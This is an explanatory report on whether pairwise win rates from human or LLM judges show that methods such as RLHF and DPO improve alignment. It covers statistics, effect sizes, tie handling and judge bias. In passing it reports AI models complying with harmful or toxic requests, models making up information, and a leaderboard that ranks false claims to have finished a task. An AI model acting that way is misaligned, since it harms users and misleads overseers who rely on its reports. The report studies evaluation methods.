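# Interpreting pairwise win rates as evidence of alignment improvements

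## What a pairwise win rate is and how it came to be used as evidence of alignment

A pairwise win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers one language model's response to another's, with a tie usually counting as half a win. Researchers who train chatbots rely on it because most requests to chatbots have no single correct answer. Nobody can mark a cover letter right or wrong, for example, but most readers can say which of two they would rather send. Papers and company announcements often treat a higher win rate as a sign that a training method has made a model better aligned. Alignment here means how far a model does what its users and developers intend, honestly and without causing harm.

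### One comparison from start to finish

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) includes a request for five ideas on regaining enthusiasm for one's career as an example of the kind of prompt customers send. To compare two models on a prompt like this, researchers have each model write a response. A judge, who may be a person or another large language model (an "LLM judge"), reads the prompt and both responses, usually without knowing which model wrote which, and picks the better response or, where the rules allow, declares a tie. The researchers repeat this for every prompt in their set and average the verdicts, counting a tie as half a win. If model A wins 270 of 500 comparisons, ties 40 and loses 190, its win rate against model B is (270 + 20) / 500, or 58%.

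Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, write the same quantity as a formula:

win rate(m, b) = 100 × E_x[ f(z_m, z_b, x) ]

Here m is the tested model, b its opponent, x a prompt, and z_m and z_b the two responses. The judge's verdict f runs from 0 (the opponent's response is better) to 1 (the tested model's is better), and E_x means the average over prompts. A model compared with itself scores 50%, and if A's win rate against B is 58%, then B's against A is 42%. The win rate also depends on the choice of opponent, prompts and judge, which a bare "58%" leaves out.

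### The training methods under comparison

A language model is pretrained to predict the next word of internet text, so without further training it often continues a request instead of answering it. When Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3, in French, to write a short story about a time-travelling frog, it produced three more story assignments. The methods that researchers most often compare by win rate are all meant to correct this.

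Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest method. People write good responses to a sample of prompts, and developers train the model to imitate those responses. Other methods usually start from an SFT model, so win rates are often measured against it.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds human judgments of the model's own outputs. Labellers rank several responses to the same prompt (between four and nine in Ouyang et al.). Developers train a separate network, the reward model, to predict which response a labeller would prefer. They then adjust the language model, usually with proximal policy optimization (PPO), so that its responses receive high predicted scores. A penalty keeps the model close to the SFT version, because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data.

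Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from a known formula for the best model under that penalty, given any reward function. It rearranges the formula so that the reward for a response depends on how much more probable the trained model makes it than the starting model did. Training then becomes a classification problem on pairs of responses. Each step raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, and gives the most weight to pairs that the model currently ranks wrongly. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits DPO with simpler implementation and more stable training.

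### Three ways of collecting verdicts

The oldest of the common set-ups uses paid human labellers. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, selected them with a screening test, and gave them written instructions and a shared chat room for questions. The instructions put helpfulness first during the collection of training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The prompts came from customers whose data was not used in training. Every tested model was compared with the same model, known as a fixed baseline. This was an SFT model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), chosen because its performance was near the middle of the range. Labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and to save money the researchers had most comparisons judged by a single labeller each.

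An LLM judge does similar work for ten or twenty dollars per model. AlpacaEval, described by Dubois and colleagues, has 805 instructions chosen to represent what users typed into the web demo of Alpaca, an early instruction-following model. GPT-4 Turbo is both the fixed baseline and the judge. The judge gives a probability instead of picking a winner, so a weak preference moves the average less than a strong one. LLM judges tend to favour long responses, so Dubois and colleagues added a length-controlled win rate, which uses a regression to estimate what the win rate would be if both models' responses were equally long.

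Arena-Hard is the other benchmark that recurs in these papers. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) started with 200,000 queries that people had typed into a public voting site. They sorted the queries into 4,000 topics and had GPT-4 Turbo score each one on seven qualities, including specificity and technical accuracy. After discarding the low scorers, they drew two prompts from each of 250 topics, for a total of 500 in the first version. The fixed baseline was GPT-4-0314, an early release of GPT-4. The LLM judge rates each pair of responses on a five-point scale, from strong preference for one to strong preference for the other. It rates every pair twice, with the order swapped the second time, which is meant to cancel any preference for a position. This yields 1,000 judgments per tested model.

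Those queries came from Chatbot Arena, a voting site that was renamed Arena in January 2026. A visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes, and only then learns which models they were. Visitors can also vote "tie" or "both are bad", as Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena*. They had collected about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users by January 2024. By June 2026, Arena was reporting more than 82 million votes. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business*, described its leaderboard as one that every major lab uses.

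Arena compares each model with many opponents instead of one fixed baseline. Chiang and colleagues deliberately paired models of similar strength more often, because those take the most votes to tell apart. In their early data, GPT-4 Turbo had a win rate of 68% over 2,564 comparisons with an older GPT-4, and 90% over 144 comparisons with the much smaller Mistral 7B. A plain average over all of a model's comparisons would therefore be higher if the model met weaker opponents.

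### From verdicts to scores

The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952, deals with this problem. It gives each system one strength score, s, and derives every win probability from the difference between two scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(s_B − s_A))

Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A statistician fits the scores by finding the set that makes the recorded verdicts most probable. The fitted scores also imply a win probability for two models that were never compared directly, provided that one score per model captures how it performs against every other model.

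Arena at first published Elo ratings, after the system that ranks chess players. Chiang and colleagues switched to Bradley-Terry because it suits statistical estimation better, but the published numbers still look like chess ratings. LMArena's *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* describes the conversion, which multiplies the scores by 400 and adds 1,000, as purely cosmetic. On the standard Elo scale, with R for a model's rating and p for the probability that A beats B, the formula is:

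p = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

and, read in the other direction:

R_A − R_B = 400 × log₁₀( p / (1 − p) )

A lead of 400 Elo points thus means ten-to-one odds, or a win probability of about 91%.

The Bradley-Terry formula is also used in training. RLHF reward models commonly assume it, and Rafailov and colleagues derive DPO's training objective from it. Training on preferences therefore optimizes something very close to what the evaluation measures, which makes the win rate a natural way to judge these methods. For the same reason, any optimization that works should raise the win rate, whatever else changes in the model.

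### From InstructGPT to a headline number

In January 2022 OpenAI released InstructGPT, a set of GPT-3 models further trained with SFT and then RLHF. The announcement, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), led with labellers' preferences and concluded that the techniques were effective at "significantly improving the alignment of general-purpose AI systems with human intentions". Ouyang and colleagues published the details in March. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to those of GPT-3 at the same size 85% of the time (±3 points), and 71% of the time (±4 points) when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples to help it follow instructions. They even preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

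Ouyang and colleagues called a model aligned if it was helpful, honest and harmless, and used labeller preference as their main metric. They wrote that they had aligned the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and themselves, and did not claim to have aligned it with human values in general.

Later papers on preference training gave the win rate more prominence. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on summarizing Reddit posts, using GPT-4 to compare each summary with a human-written one. DPO's win rate was about 61% and PPO's was 57%. When human judges compared the two methods' summaries directly, they preferred DPO's 58% of the time.

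By 2026 this way of reporting results had become routine. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) uses win rate as its primary metric on AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, and also reports standard tests to check that training has not damaged general abilities. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) summarizes its method's advantage as an average win-rate improvement of 4.7% over the best alternative.

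Some later papers use stronger wording than the DPO paper's evaluation does. *MixDPO* (2026) measures "overall alignment performance" by AlpacaEval win rate against an SFT model trained on the same data. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) uses the 805 AlpacaEval prompts to compare each trained model with the same model before training, and says this win rate "isolates the utility gained by preference alignment". That is a causal claim, which a win rate alone cannot establish.

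### The inference in six premises

The argument is that method A aligns models better than method B because judges preferred the model trained with method A in more than half of the comparisons. This conclusion depends on six premises.

1. **The difference is not chance.** A fresh sample of prompts, responses and verdicts would still put A's model ahead.
2. **The judge's verdicts track the preferences they stand for.** An LLM judge stands in for people. Paid labellers are stand-ins too, since they did not write the prompts and have to guess what the user wanted.
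3. **The result holds on the prompts that matter.** Five hundred demanding, mostly technical queries are a different thing from the full range of requests a deployed model receives.
4. **It does not depend on the opponent.** A's model would also come out ahead if both models faced some other baseline, or each other.
5. **The training method caused it.** The lead does not come from better data, more careful tuning or a lucky training run.
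6. **What is preferred is better aligned.** The qualities that win comparisons are the ones that make a model honest, safe and faithful to what people intend.

The premises fail in different ways. If the difference is due to chance, it needs no further explanation. A lead that exists only for one judge, one prompt set or one opponent may be real but still be weak evidence of how the model will do elsewhere. If something other than the training method produced the lead, adopting that method will not reproduce it. Even if none of these problems applies, the preferred model may be no more truthful than its rival. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (Li, 2026) makes a related point about a similar measure, the rate at which a model's own scoring of responses agrees with a set of recorded preferences. Li argues that comparisons of mathematical answers and comparisons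 of safety behaviour define different targets, so agreement with either one is not a complete measure of alignment.

InstructGPT is a good test case because Ouyang and colleagues gathered some evidence on every premise. They reported margins of error. They also recruited a separate group of labellers who had produced no training data, and this group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original labellers. The results changed little between prompts that customers had written for GPT-3 and prompts written for InstructGPT. The choice of opponent mattered more, since InstructGPT's win rate fell from 85% to 71% against a better-prompted GPT-3.

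The two models share an architecture and differ in their further training, so the 85% win rate is fair evidence that the combination of demonstrations, rankings and reinforcement learning caused the preference. It does not isolate the effect of RLHF, for which InstructGPT's win rate of about 73% against the SFT baseline is more relevant.

The evidence that the preferred model was also better aligned is mixed. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs when the prompt asked for a respectful answer, but it had no such advantage without that request, and it did not improve on tests for social bias. When a prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. A model that is better at following instructions will also be better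 at following harmful ones, and a preference score measured on ordinary customer prompts would hardly reflect this. Arena, whose main rankings are based on preference votes, has since added a separate alignment ranking that covers such things as false claims to have finished a task, according to *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家.

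## How large an improvement a given win rate represents

If model A has a 55% win rate against model B, a response from A has a 55% chance of beating one from B, counting a tie as half a win. Statisticians call this quantity the probability of superiority and use it to measure how far apart two groups are. McGraw and Wong proposed it in 1992 as an effect size (a measure of how large a difference is) that people without statistical training could follow. In their main example, which the teaching note *CL* (Wuensch, 2015) goes through, young men averaged 69.7 inches in height and young women 64.3. Given the spread of heights in each group, a randomly chosen man will be taller than a randomly chosen woman 92% of the time.

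McGraw and Wong introduced the measure for normal distributions, and Vargha and Delaney (2000) generalized it to other kinds of scores, including discrete ones. Its other names include the Mann-Whitney parameter, the probabilistic index and the area under the ROC curve (Greenland, Fay and colleagues, 2020, *On Causal Inferences for Personalized Medicine*).

### Converting a win rate to other scales

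The table below converts a win rate, p, into two more familiar units. One is the lead in Elo points, which follows from the formula in the previous section. The other is the standardized mean difference, d. This is the gap between the two models' average quality scores, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If both sets of scores follow normal curves with the same standard deviation, and the two scores in each comparison are independent, then:

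p = Φ( d / √2 ), and so d = √2 × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. The √2 is there because the difference between two independent scores varies more than either score.

| Win rate | Odds of winning | Elo lead | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 55% | 1.22 | 35 | 0.18 |
| 60% | 1.50 | 70 | 0.36 |
| 65% | 1.86 | 108 | 0.54 |
| 70% | 2.33 | 147 | 0.74 |
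| 75% | 3.00 | 191 | 0.95 |
| 80% | 4.00 | 241 | 1.19 |
| 90% | 9.00 | 382 | 1.81 |
| 95% | 19.0 | 512 | 2.33 |
| 99% | 99.0 | 798 | 3.29 |

Psychologists conventionally call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, which correspond to win rates of about 56%, 64% and 71%. For comparison, Wuensch also reproduces differences between men and women that are equivalent to win rates of 55% for scores on the verbal part of the ACT, an American college admissions test, and 78% for body weight.

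By these standards, InstructGPT's 85% win rate against GPT-3 was a very large effect (301 Elo points, or a d of about 1.5). Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time, which is a fairly small effect (56 points, or a d of about 0.3).

For a single pair of models, the Elo column only restates the win rate in other units. The d column depends on the scores being normally distributed with equal spread, which nobody can check from the verdicts alone.

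### Why subtracting win rates misleads

Papers often list each method's win rate against a fixed baseline. The same difference between two of these win rates represents a larger improvement near 100% than near 50%. One percentage point equals about 7 Elo points near a win rate of 50%, 19 near 90% and 37 near 95%. No model can win more than 100% of its comparisons, so the differences between strong models' win rates shrink as they approach that limit.

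The Bradley-Terry model makes it possible to work out what two baseline results imply about a head-to-head comparison. If A's odds of beating the baseline are o_A, and C's are o_C, then:

P(A beats C) = o_A / (o_A + o_C)

A 60% win rate means odds of 1.5, and 55% means odds of 1.22, so A should beat C in 1.5 / (1.5 + 1.22), or 55%, of comparisons.

| A against the baseline | C against the baseline | Difference | Implied win rate of A against C |
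|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55% | 5 points | 55% |
| 92% | 90% | 2 points | 56% |
| 99% | 98% | 1 point | 67% |

Ranking these three improvements by the differences alone would put them in exactly the wrong order. Averages have the same problem. If the 4.7% average improvement in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* is in percentage points, it corresponds to about 33 Elo points for a model that starts at 50% and about 119 for one that starts at 90%.

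The implied win rates are only as accurate as the Bradley-Terry model, which relies on a strong assumption. In an example from Zhang and Ranganath (2025), *Preference learning made easy*, A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time. Under the model, A must then beat C about 77.8% of the time, not just more than half the time.

The DPO paper's win rates against the baseline (61% for DPO, 57% for PPO) imply that DPO should beat PPO about 54% of the time, but it won 58% of the time in the direct comparison. The two kinds of comparison had different judges, so the gap may reflect the judges rather than an error in the formula. The direct comparison is still the better evidence of whether DPO beats PPO, because it needs no conversion.

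### Same prompt or random draws

McGraw and Wong's example pairs a man and a woman chosen independently, whereas most chatbot evaluations pair two models' answers to the same prompt. Switching from one way of pairing to the other can reverse which side wins more often, even when every score stays the same. This is known as Hand's paradox, after the statistician David Hand, who described it in 1992.

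Greenland and colleagues illustrate the paradox with patients in a drug trial. Their numbers work equally well for prompts. Suppose that A's responses to three prompts deserve scores of 2, 4 and 6, and that B's deserve 1, 3 and 5 in some order:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompts that A wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's scores | 2 | 4 | 6 | |
| B's scores, first case | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 of 3 |
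| B's scores, second case | 3 | 5 | 1 | 1 of 3 |

In both cases, a random A score beats a random B score in six of the nine possible pairings, or 67%. Yet A's same-prompt win rate is 100% in one case and 33% in the other. In the 33% case, A wins one prompt by five points and loses the other two by one point each. Random pairing partly reflects the size of that win, because A's 6 also beats B's scores on the other prompts.

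Greenland and colleagues note that if both models' scores are normally distributed with equal spread, a reversal is possible whenever the random-draw figure is between 17% and 83%. Most published win rates fall in that range. According to *Longitudinal Outcomes Truncated by Death* (2026), ruling out a reversal takes strong assumptions. A constant effect would be enough, but for language models this would mean that A is better than B by the same amount on every prompt, which few chatbot users would expect.

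Win rates are harder to interpret in medicine than in AI research. A patient in an ordinary trial receives either the drug or the placebo, so nobody can observe what share of patients would have done better on the drug. In *Rethinking the Win Ratio*, Even and Josse (2025) propose comparing each treated patient with an untreated patient who has similar characteristics. In their small example, a treatment helps four patients out of six. Comparing every treated patient with every untreated one gives a win proportion of 44%, which makes the treatment look harmful, while matching similar patients gives 67%.

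A benchmark that sends the same prompts to both models matches their responses by prompt, so its win rate is a fair measure of how often A's response is better than B's. A company that shows each model to different users and then compares their ratings is only comparing random draws from each model's ratings, so it cannot read the result as the share of requests that A handles better.

Models usually give a different response each time they answer a prompt, so a win rate depends partly on chance even when both models answer the same prompts. A 60% win rate could mean that A has a 60% chance of winning on every prompt. It could also mean that A always wins on 60% of prompts and always loses on the rest, in which case B would be better for users whose requests resemble the prompts A loses. Telling these possibilities apart requires several responses per prompt.

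Using the same prompts also changes the conversion to d. Some prompts are easier than others, so the two models' scores tend to rise and fall together. If r is the correlation between them, the formula becomes:

p = Φ( d / √(2(1 − r)) )

With a correlation of 0.8, a same-prompt win rate of 60% corresponds to a d of only 0.16, compared with 0.36 in the table above. Wuensch objects to McGraw and Wong's use of this correction in reporting effect sizes, because it makes the same difference in averages look larger. So when both models answered the same prompts, the d values in the table are probably too high for comparing the gap with the overall spread of quality.

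### How often and by how much

A win rate counts wins without regard to their size. Suppose that A's response is better than B's by 1 point on nine prompts and worse by 20 points on the tenth. A wins 90% of the comparisons, which the table converts to a lead of 382 Elo points and a d of 1.81. But A's average score is lower than B's by 1.1 points:

(9 × 1 − 20) / 10 = −1.1

The value of d calculated directly from the score differences is about −0.25. The conversion was wrong because the differences are far from normally distributed. In practice, nine of A's answers might be slightly better worded, while the tenth might recommend a dangerous dose of a drug.

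A small improvement can also produce a high win rate. Greenland and colleagues describe a hypothetical diet drug that makes everyone who takes it lose exactly one pound. The drug beats the placebo in every same-person comparison, yet few people would pay much for it.

Levtsov and Ustalov (2025), in *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, found a real case that resembles the nine-to-one example. Their study, from the student workshop of the Association for Computational Linguistics, compared average scores with Bradley-Terry rankings on three datasets. In one task, detecting toxic comments, nine classifiers scored each comment between 0 and 1, and the classifier whose score was closer to the right answer won each pairwise comparison.

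The classifier XGBoost had the lowest accuracy of the nine, at 75%, but came first in the pairwise ranking. It output only 0 or 1, so each time it was right, it narrowly beat every classifier that had output something like 0.97. Its errors were as large as possible. When Levtsov and Ustalov rounded all the classifiers' outputs to 0 or 1, the narrow wins became ties and XGBoost fell to last place.

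They also tested rare, serious errors directly. This time the task was to rewrite a text to reverse its emotional tone. They took the outputs of six methods, made a damaged copy of each set by adding long strings of random characters to 5% of the texts, and ranked all twelve sets together. The damaged copy of Llama 2's outputs came ninth by average edit distance (the number of character changes needed to reach the reference text) but fifth in the pairwise ranking, narrowly ahead of the undamaged outputs of Llama 2's predecessor.

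One of the average scores, chrF, which measures overlapping characters, also barely changed. This suggests that the results depend on how much a single response can worsen each score. Edit distance counts every junk character, so one bad response can raise it a lot. The same response can lower chrF by only a limited amount, and it can lose only one pairwise comparison.

Levtsov and Ustalov consider it a strength of pairwise comparisons that a few bad outputs do not outweigh a model's generally good performance, but they also warn that a 5% error rate can be a substantial difference, and recommend using several measures. Ruscio and Gera (2013), who favour a probability-based effect size, likewise list sensitivity to outliers among the drawbacks of d. However, an outlier in a safety evaluation may be the most important response, rather than a measurement error or an oddity as in many other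 fields.

### What pairwise data can reveal

The measure that Li proposes, a single model's rate of agreement with recorded preferences, ignores size in the same way as a win rate. Formally, it is the probability that the model's scoring, S, puts a preferred response y⁺ above a rejected response y⁻ to the same prompt x, over some specified population of such pairs:

P( S(x, y⁺) > S(x, y⁻) )

The win rate on any particular benchmark estimates this probability. Li also calculated the average margin between the two scores to see what the win rate leaves out.

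The test used eight Qwen2.5 models and 5,120 pairs from RewardBench, a public collection of preferred and rejected responses. Each response's score was the average log-probability that a model gave to its tokens (words or parts of words). The base 7-billion-parameter model agreed with the recorded preferences on 72.6% of pairs and an instruction-tuned 3-billion-parameter model on 72.3%, effectively a tie. But the smaller model's average margin was clearly larger, at 0.27 against 0.20. Two models can therefore agree with a set of preferences about equally often but by different margins.

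Li also points out that pairwise preferences reveal the order of responses but not the distances between them, so stretching the quality scale without changing the order leaves every preference the same. In the nine-to-one example, if A's 20-point loss were a 2-point loss, all ten verdicts would be the same, but A's average would now be 0.7 points higher than B's. No one could distinguish the two cases from those verdicts alone.

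### The case for the win rate

Averaging scores instead of using pairwise comparisons works only if the scores are meaningful. *From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) examined 480 responses that a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, and the much stronger GPT-5 had both rated. GPT-4.1-nano, scoring from 0 to 1, gave exactly 0.85 to 61% of the responses, and its scores had a correlation of only 0.39 with GPT-5's.

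The small model did better at ordering responses. When it scored two responses differently, GPT-5 agreed about which was better 74% of the time. In a smaller set of comparisons on the same prompt, the two models agreed in 22 of the 26 cases where the small model did not tie. Sood concludes that a win rate is often the better target because the information about size that it discards was already unreliable. He makes an exception for safety thresholds and cost-benefit calculations, which need a measure of size.

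Zhang and Ranganath make a more ambitious argument. They call the win rate "the only evaluation that can matter based on preference data alone", and they prove this from two assumptions:

1. **The evaluation respects preferences.** When there is one prompt and one response from each model, a model's score must go up whenever the probability that judges prefer its response goes up.
2. **The evaluation respects frequencies.** Prompts and responses must count in proportion to how often they occur. If 70% of prompts are about cooking and 30% about law, the overall score must be 70% of the cooking score plus 30% of the law score. The same rule applies to the mix of responses that each model produces.

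The proof is short. Any evaluation is a mixture of single cases, each with one prompt and two responses. The first assumption says what the score in a single case can depend on, and the second says how to combine the cases. The result must have this form:

score = E[ h( P(A's response is preferred to B's) ) ]

E is the average over prompts and over both models' responses, and h is any increasing function of the probability. If h leaves the probability unchanged, the result is the ordinary win rate.

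The argument rules out some popular alternatives, such as checking how often a model ranks the responses in a fixed dataset correctly. This violates the second assumption because the model may hardly ever write those responses.

The nine-to-one example shows how much the argument leaves open. Suppose first that judges always recognize the better response, however small the difference. A's probability of winning is then 1 on nine prompts and 0 on the tenth. A's score is 0.9 × h(1) + 0.1 × h(0), and B's is 0.1 × h(1) + 0.9 × h(0). Since h(1) is greater than h(0), A comes out ahead for every finite choice of h, and the size of its 20-point loss doesn't affect the result.

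Now suppose that judges are less certain about small differences, and that their preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model with one point of quality equal to one unit of strength. They prefer A's response about 73% of the time on each of the nine prompts and almost never on the tenth. A's ordinary win rate drops to 66%, but A still wins. However, h could also be the log-odds, ln( p / (1 − p) ). Under the Bradley-Terry model, this turns each probability back into the original difference in quality. The average is −1.1, so B is better by this measure. Both calculations satisfy Zhang and Ranganath's assumptions, but they lead to different choices of model.

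Zhang and Ranganath prove that under the Bradley-Terry model, every version of h has the same ideal model, one that always gives the best possible response. Their proof does not show how imperfect models such as A and B compare.

The log-odds version is also hard to use in practice to recover the size of a difference. If A lost the tenth prompt by 5 points instead of 20, A would have the higher average, but the verdicts would hardly change. Judges would prefer B's response 99.3% of the time instead of practically always. Distinguishing those two rates would take hundreds of verdicts on that one prompt, and most benchmarks collect one or two.

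A more basic problem is that preference probabilities measure how consistently judges favour a response, not how much better it is. Judges may be as unanimous in preferring a response that corrects a spelling mistake as in preferring one that corrects a lethal dose.

People who care most about worst cases may also dispute the assumption about frequencies, which gives a disaster on one prompt in a thousand a weight of one in a thousand. Zhang and Ranganath let the evaluator choose the prompts, so one remedy within their framework is to include more of the dangerous ones. If half the prompts were like the tenth, A's win rate with judges who always spot the better response would fall from 90% to 50%.

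## What ties mean and how counting them changes the result

So far this report has counted a tie as half a win. Some evaluators instead leave ties out, some count them as full wins, and some give them no credit. The choice can change a win rate substantially because ties are common. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied three sets of votes from Arena, and ties made up roughly 30–40% of each.

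### Four win rates from the same verdicts

Suppose that a judge compares A's and B's responses to 200 prompts. A wins 70 comparisons, ties 80 and loses 50.

| Counting rule | Calculation for A | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half credit | (70 + 40) / 200 | 55% | 45% |
| Ties dropped | 70 / 120 | 58.3% | 41.7% |
| Wins or ties | (70 + 80) / 200 | 75% | 65% |
| Strict wins | 70 / 200 | 35% | 25% |

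With half credit or with ties dropped, the two models' scores add up to 100%, so evenly matched models each score 50%. Under the other two rules, their score depends on the share of ties, t. They each score (1 + t) / 2 on wins or ties and (1 − t) / 2 on strict wins. Here t is 40%, so they would each score 70% on wins or ties and 30% on strict wins. A scores five points higher than that under each rule, just as it scores five points above 50% with half credit.

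Dropping the ties gives a lead of 8.3 points instead of five because it spreads the same 20 extra wins over 120 comparisons, not 200. In general:

half credit − 50% = (1 − t) × (ties dropped − 50%)

If each tie counts as half a win, a judge who declares more ties pulls the win rate towards 50%. Dropping the ties avoids this but hides how rarely the judge saw a difference. For example, a model with 7 wins, 5 losses and 188 ties has a win rate of 58.3% with ties dropped, but 50.5% with ties counted as half a win.

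### Why the evidence stays the same

The scores for A range from 35% to 75%, but the evidence that A is better than B is the same in every row. To see this, start with the standard error of the half-credit figure. The usual formula for a proportion, √(p(1 − p) / n), gives 3.5 points. But that formula assumes that every comparison scores either 0 or 1. Ties score 0.5, which is close to the average, so they add very little variance. The correct calculation is:

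variance = (70 × 1² + 80 × 0.5² + 50 × 0²) / 200 − 0.55² = 0.1475

standard error = √(0.1475 / 200) = 0.027, or 2.7 points

A's five-point lead is thus about 1.8 standard errors (z = 1.84), whereas the usual formula would put it at 1.4.

The sign test takes a different route. It ignores the ties and asks how surprising a 70–50 split would be if every decided comparison were a coin toss:

z = (70 − 50) / √(70 + 50) = 1.83

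The values 1.84 and 1.83 differ slightly because the sign test calculates the variance assuming the models are equal. Under the same assumption, the half-credit calculation reduces to the sign test's formula, which doesn't include ties. Either way, A's lead falls a little short of the conventional threshold of 1.96.

Comparing a score with the wrong even mark can produce a false result in either direction. Testing A's 75% against 50% gives a z of about 8, which would make A seem certainly better. Testing A's 35% against 50% gives a z of about −4.4, which looks like strong evidence for B.

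### Four things that evaluators record as ties

A tie may mean that two responses really are equally good. It may also mean that the judge could not tell them apart, that both were bad, or that the judge changed its verdict when the responses swapped places.

How often a judge ties two responses depends partly on how it is asked to judge them. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs in two ways. When it scored each response separately from 0 to 100, 59.8% of the pairs tied. In the main experiment with this kind of scoring, the judge had used only about 20 different scores. When GPT-5 saw both responses together and could answer A, B or tie, it tied only 3.9% of the pairs.

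Most of the extra ties hid a difference that GPT-5 could detect. In 3,662 pairs, the separate scores tied although the reference ratings differed. GPT-5's direct comparisons of these pairs were 78.5% accurate. Accuracy rose from 66% where the ratings were closest to 94% where they were furthest apart.

Arena's visitors can vote "both are bad", but when ties get half credit, that vote counts the same as a tie between two excellent responses. If A and B both comply with the same harmful request, each gets half a win, just as if both had refused it equally well. Under the wins-or-ties rule, each gets credit for a success. An evaluator who wants to draw conclusions about alignment needs to count ties between bad responses separately.

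Small judges often change their verdict when the order of the two options is swapped. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters which of two passages was more relevant to a search query. The models had to choose one, and the researchers recorded a tie when swapping the order changed the choice. Human assessors had given the two passages different grades in every pair, yet the published tie rates range from 24% to 45%. The 24% is probably a misprint for 30%, since the correct, wrong and tied verdicts in that row add up to only 94%. When a model chose the same passage in both orders, it was right 85–93% of the time.

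Yu and colleagues interpret a flip as the model treating the two passages as equally relevant. Their data give some reason to doubt this, because in about three-quarters of the ties the model gave more than 95% probability to each of its contradictory choices. A judge with a strong preference for one position would do the same (see the section on judges). But these models were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, so their confidence is weak evidence for either interpretation.

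Counting flips can also underestimate how often a judge is undecided, because a judge that guessed at random would contradict itself on only half the pairs and pick a consistent "winner" on the rest.

How the researcher records ties also matters. If all 80 ties in the worked example were flips and the researcher entered each one as a win and a loss, there would be 400 verdicts, 220 of them for A. The win rate would still be 55%, but a reader could no longer identify the ties or exclude them.

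### Instructions that turn real differences into ties

LLM judges are often swayed by presentation, so researchers often tell them to ignore it. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, measured how such instructions affect ties. They began with pairs of answers that had the same content, except that one also displayed source labels and other citation-like features. Under plain instructions, GPT-5.5 chose the answer with these features 86% of the time on one set of questions. Stricter instructions replaced these preferences with ties, the correct verdict for such pairs.

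The researchers then used 100 pairs with a real but moderate difference: both answers reached the right conclusion, but one left out or weakened a necessary step in the evidence. Two human annotators both preferred the complete answer in 91 of the 100 pairs. Under a prompt that put correctness first, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the complete answer 71.5% of the time and DeepSeek V4-Flash 79%, and the rest were ties. Under the strictest prompt, which Zhao and colleagues intended as a stress test, they chose it 11–15% of the time. GPT-5.5 chose it 100% of the time under plain instructions and 2% under the strictest prompt.

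If one model always gave complete answers and its opponent always left out a step, GPT-5.5's judgments would give the better model a half-credit win rate of 100% with the plain prompt and about 51% with the strictest one. A researcher could easily mistake the second result for evidence that the two models were equal.

An ordinary accuracy check would not have caught the problem, because the three commercial judges still chose the right answer at least 93% of the time when the other was plainly wrong. Not all the additional ties were mistakes. In another 100 pairs, the answers differed so slightly that the human annotators nearly always called a tie too.

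Zhao and colleagues recovered most of the lost verdicts by splitting the judge's work into two calls. The first call reduces each answer to a plain record of its conclusion, supporting steps and omissions, without the citations, and the second compares the records. The judges then chose the complete answer 96.5–100% of the time, at more than five times the cost of a single call. Part of the improvement may come from the first call doing some of the judging, since it notes any missing support.

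### Statistical models with a place for ties

The Bradley-Terry model has only two outcomes, so Arena's early rankings counted a tie as half a win for each side. Statisticians had proposed models with a third outcome for ties decades earlier. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) applies two of them to Arena's votes.

Rao and Kupper's model, from 1967, assumes that a judge cannot perceive small differences. In each comparison the judge perceives the gap between the two strength scores plus some random noise. If the result is smaller than a threshold, η, the judge declares a tie:

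P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(η − (s_A − s_B)))

P(B wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(η + (s_A − s_B)))

The remaining probability belongs to ties. When η is zero, there are no ties and the formulas become the ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

Davidson's model, from 1970, has no threshold. Let a = e^(s_A) and b = e^(s_B). The three outcomes then have probabilities in these proportions:

A wins : tie : B wins = a : ν√(ab) : b

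Here ν sets how common ties are but doesn't affect the odds of an A win against a B win, which are always a to b.

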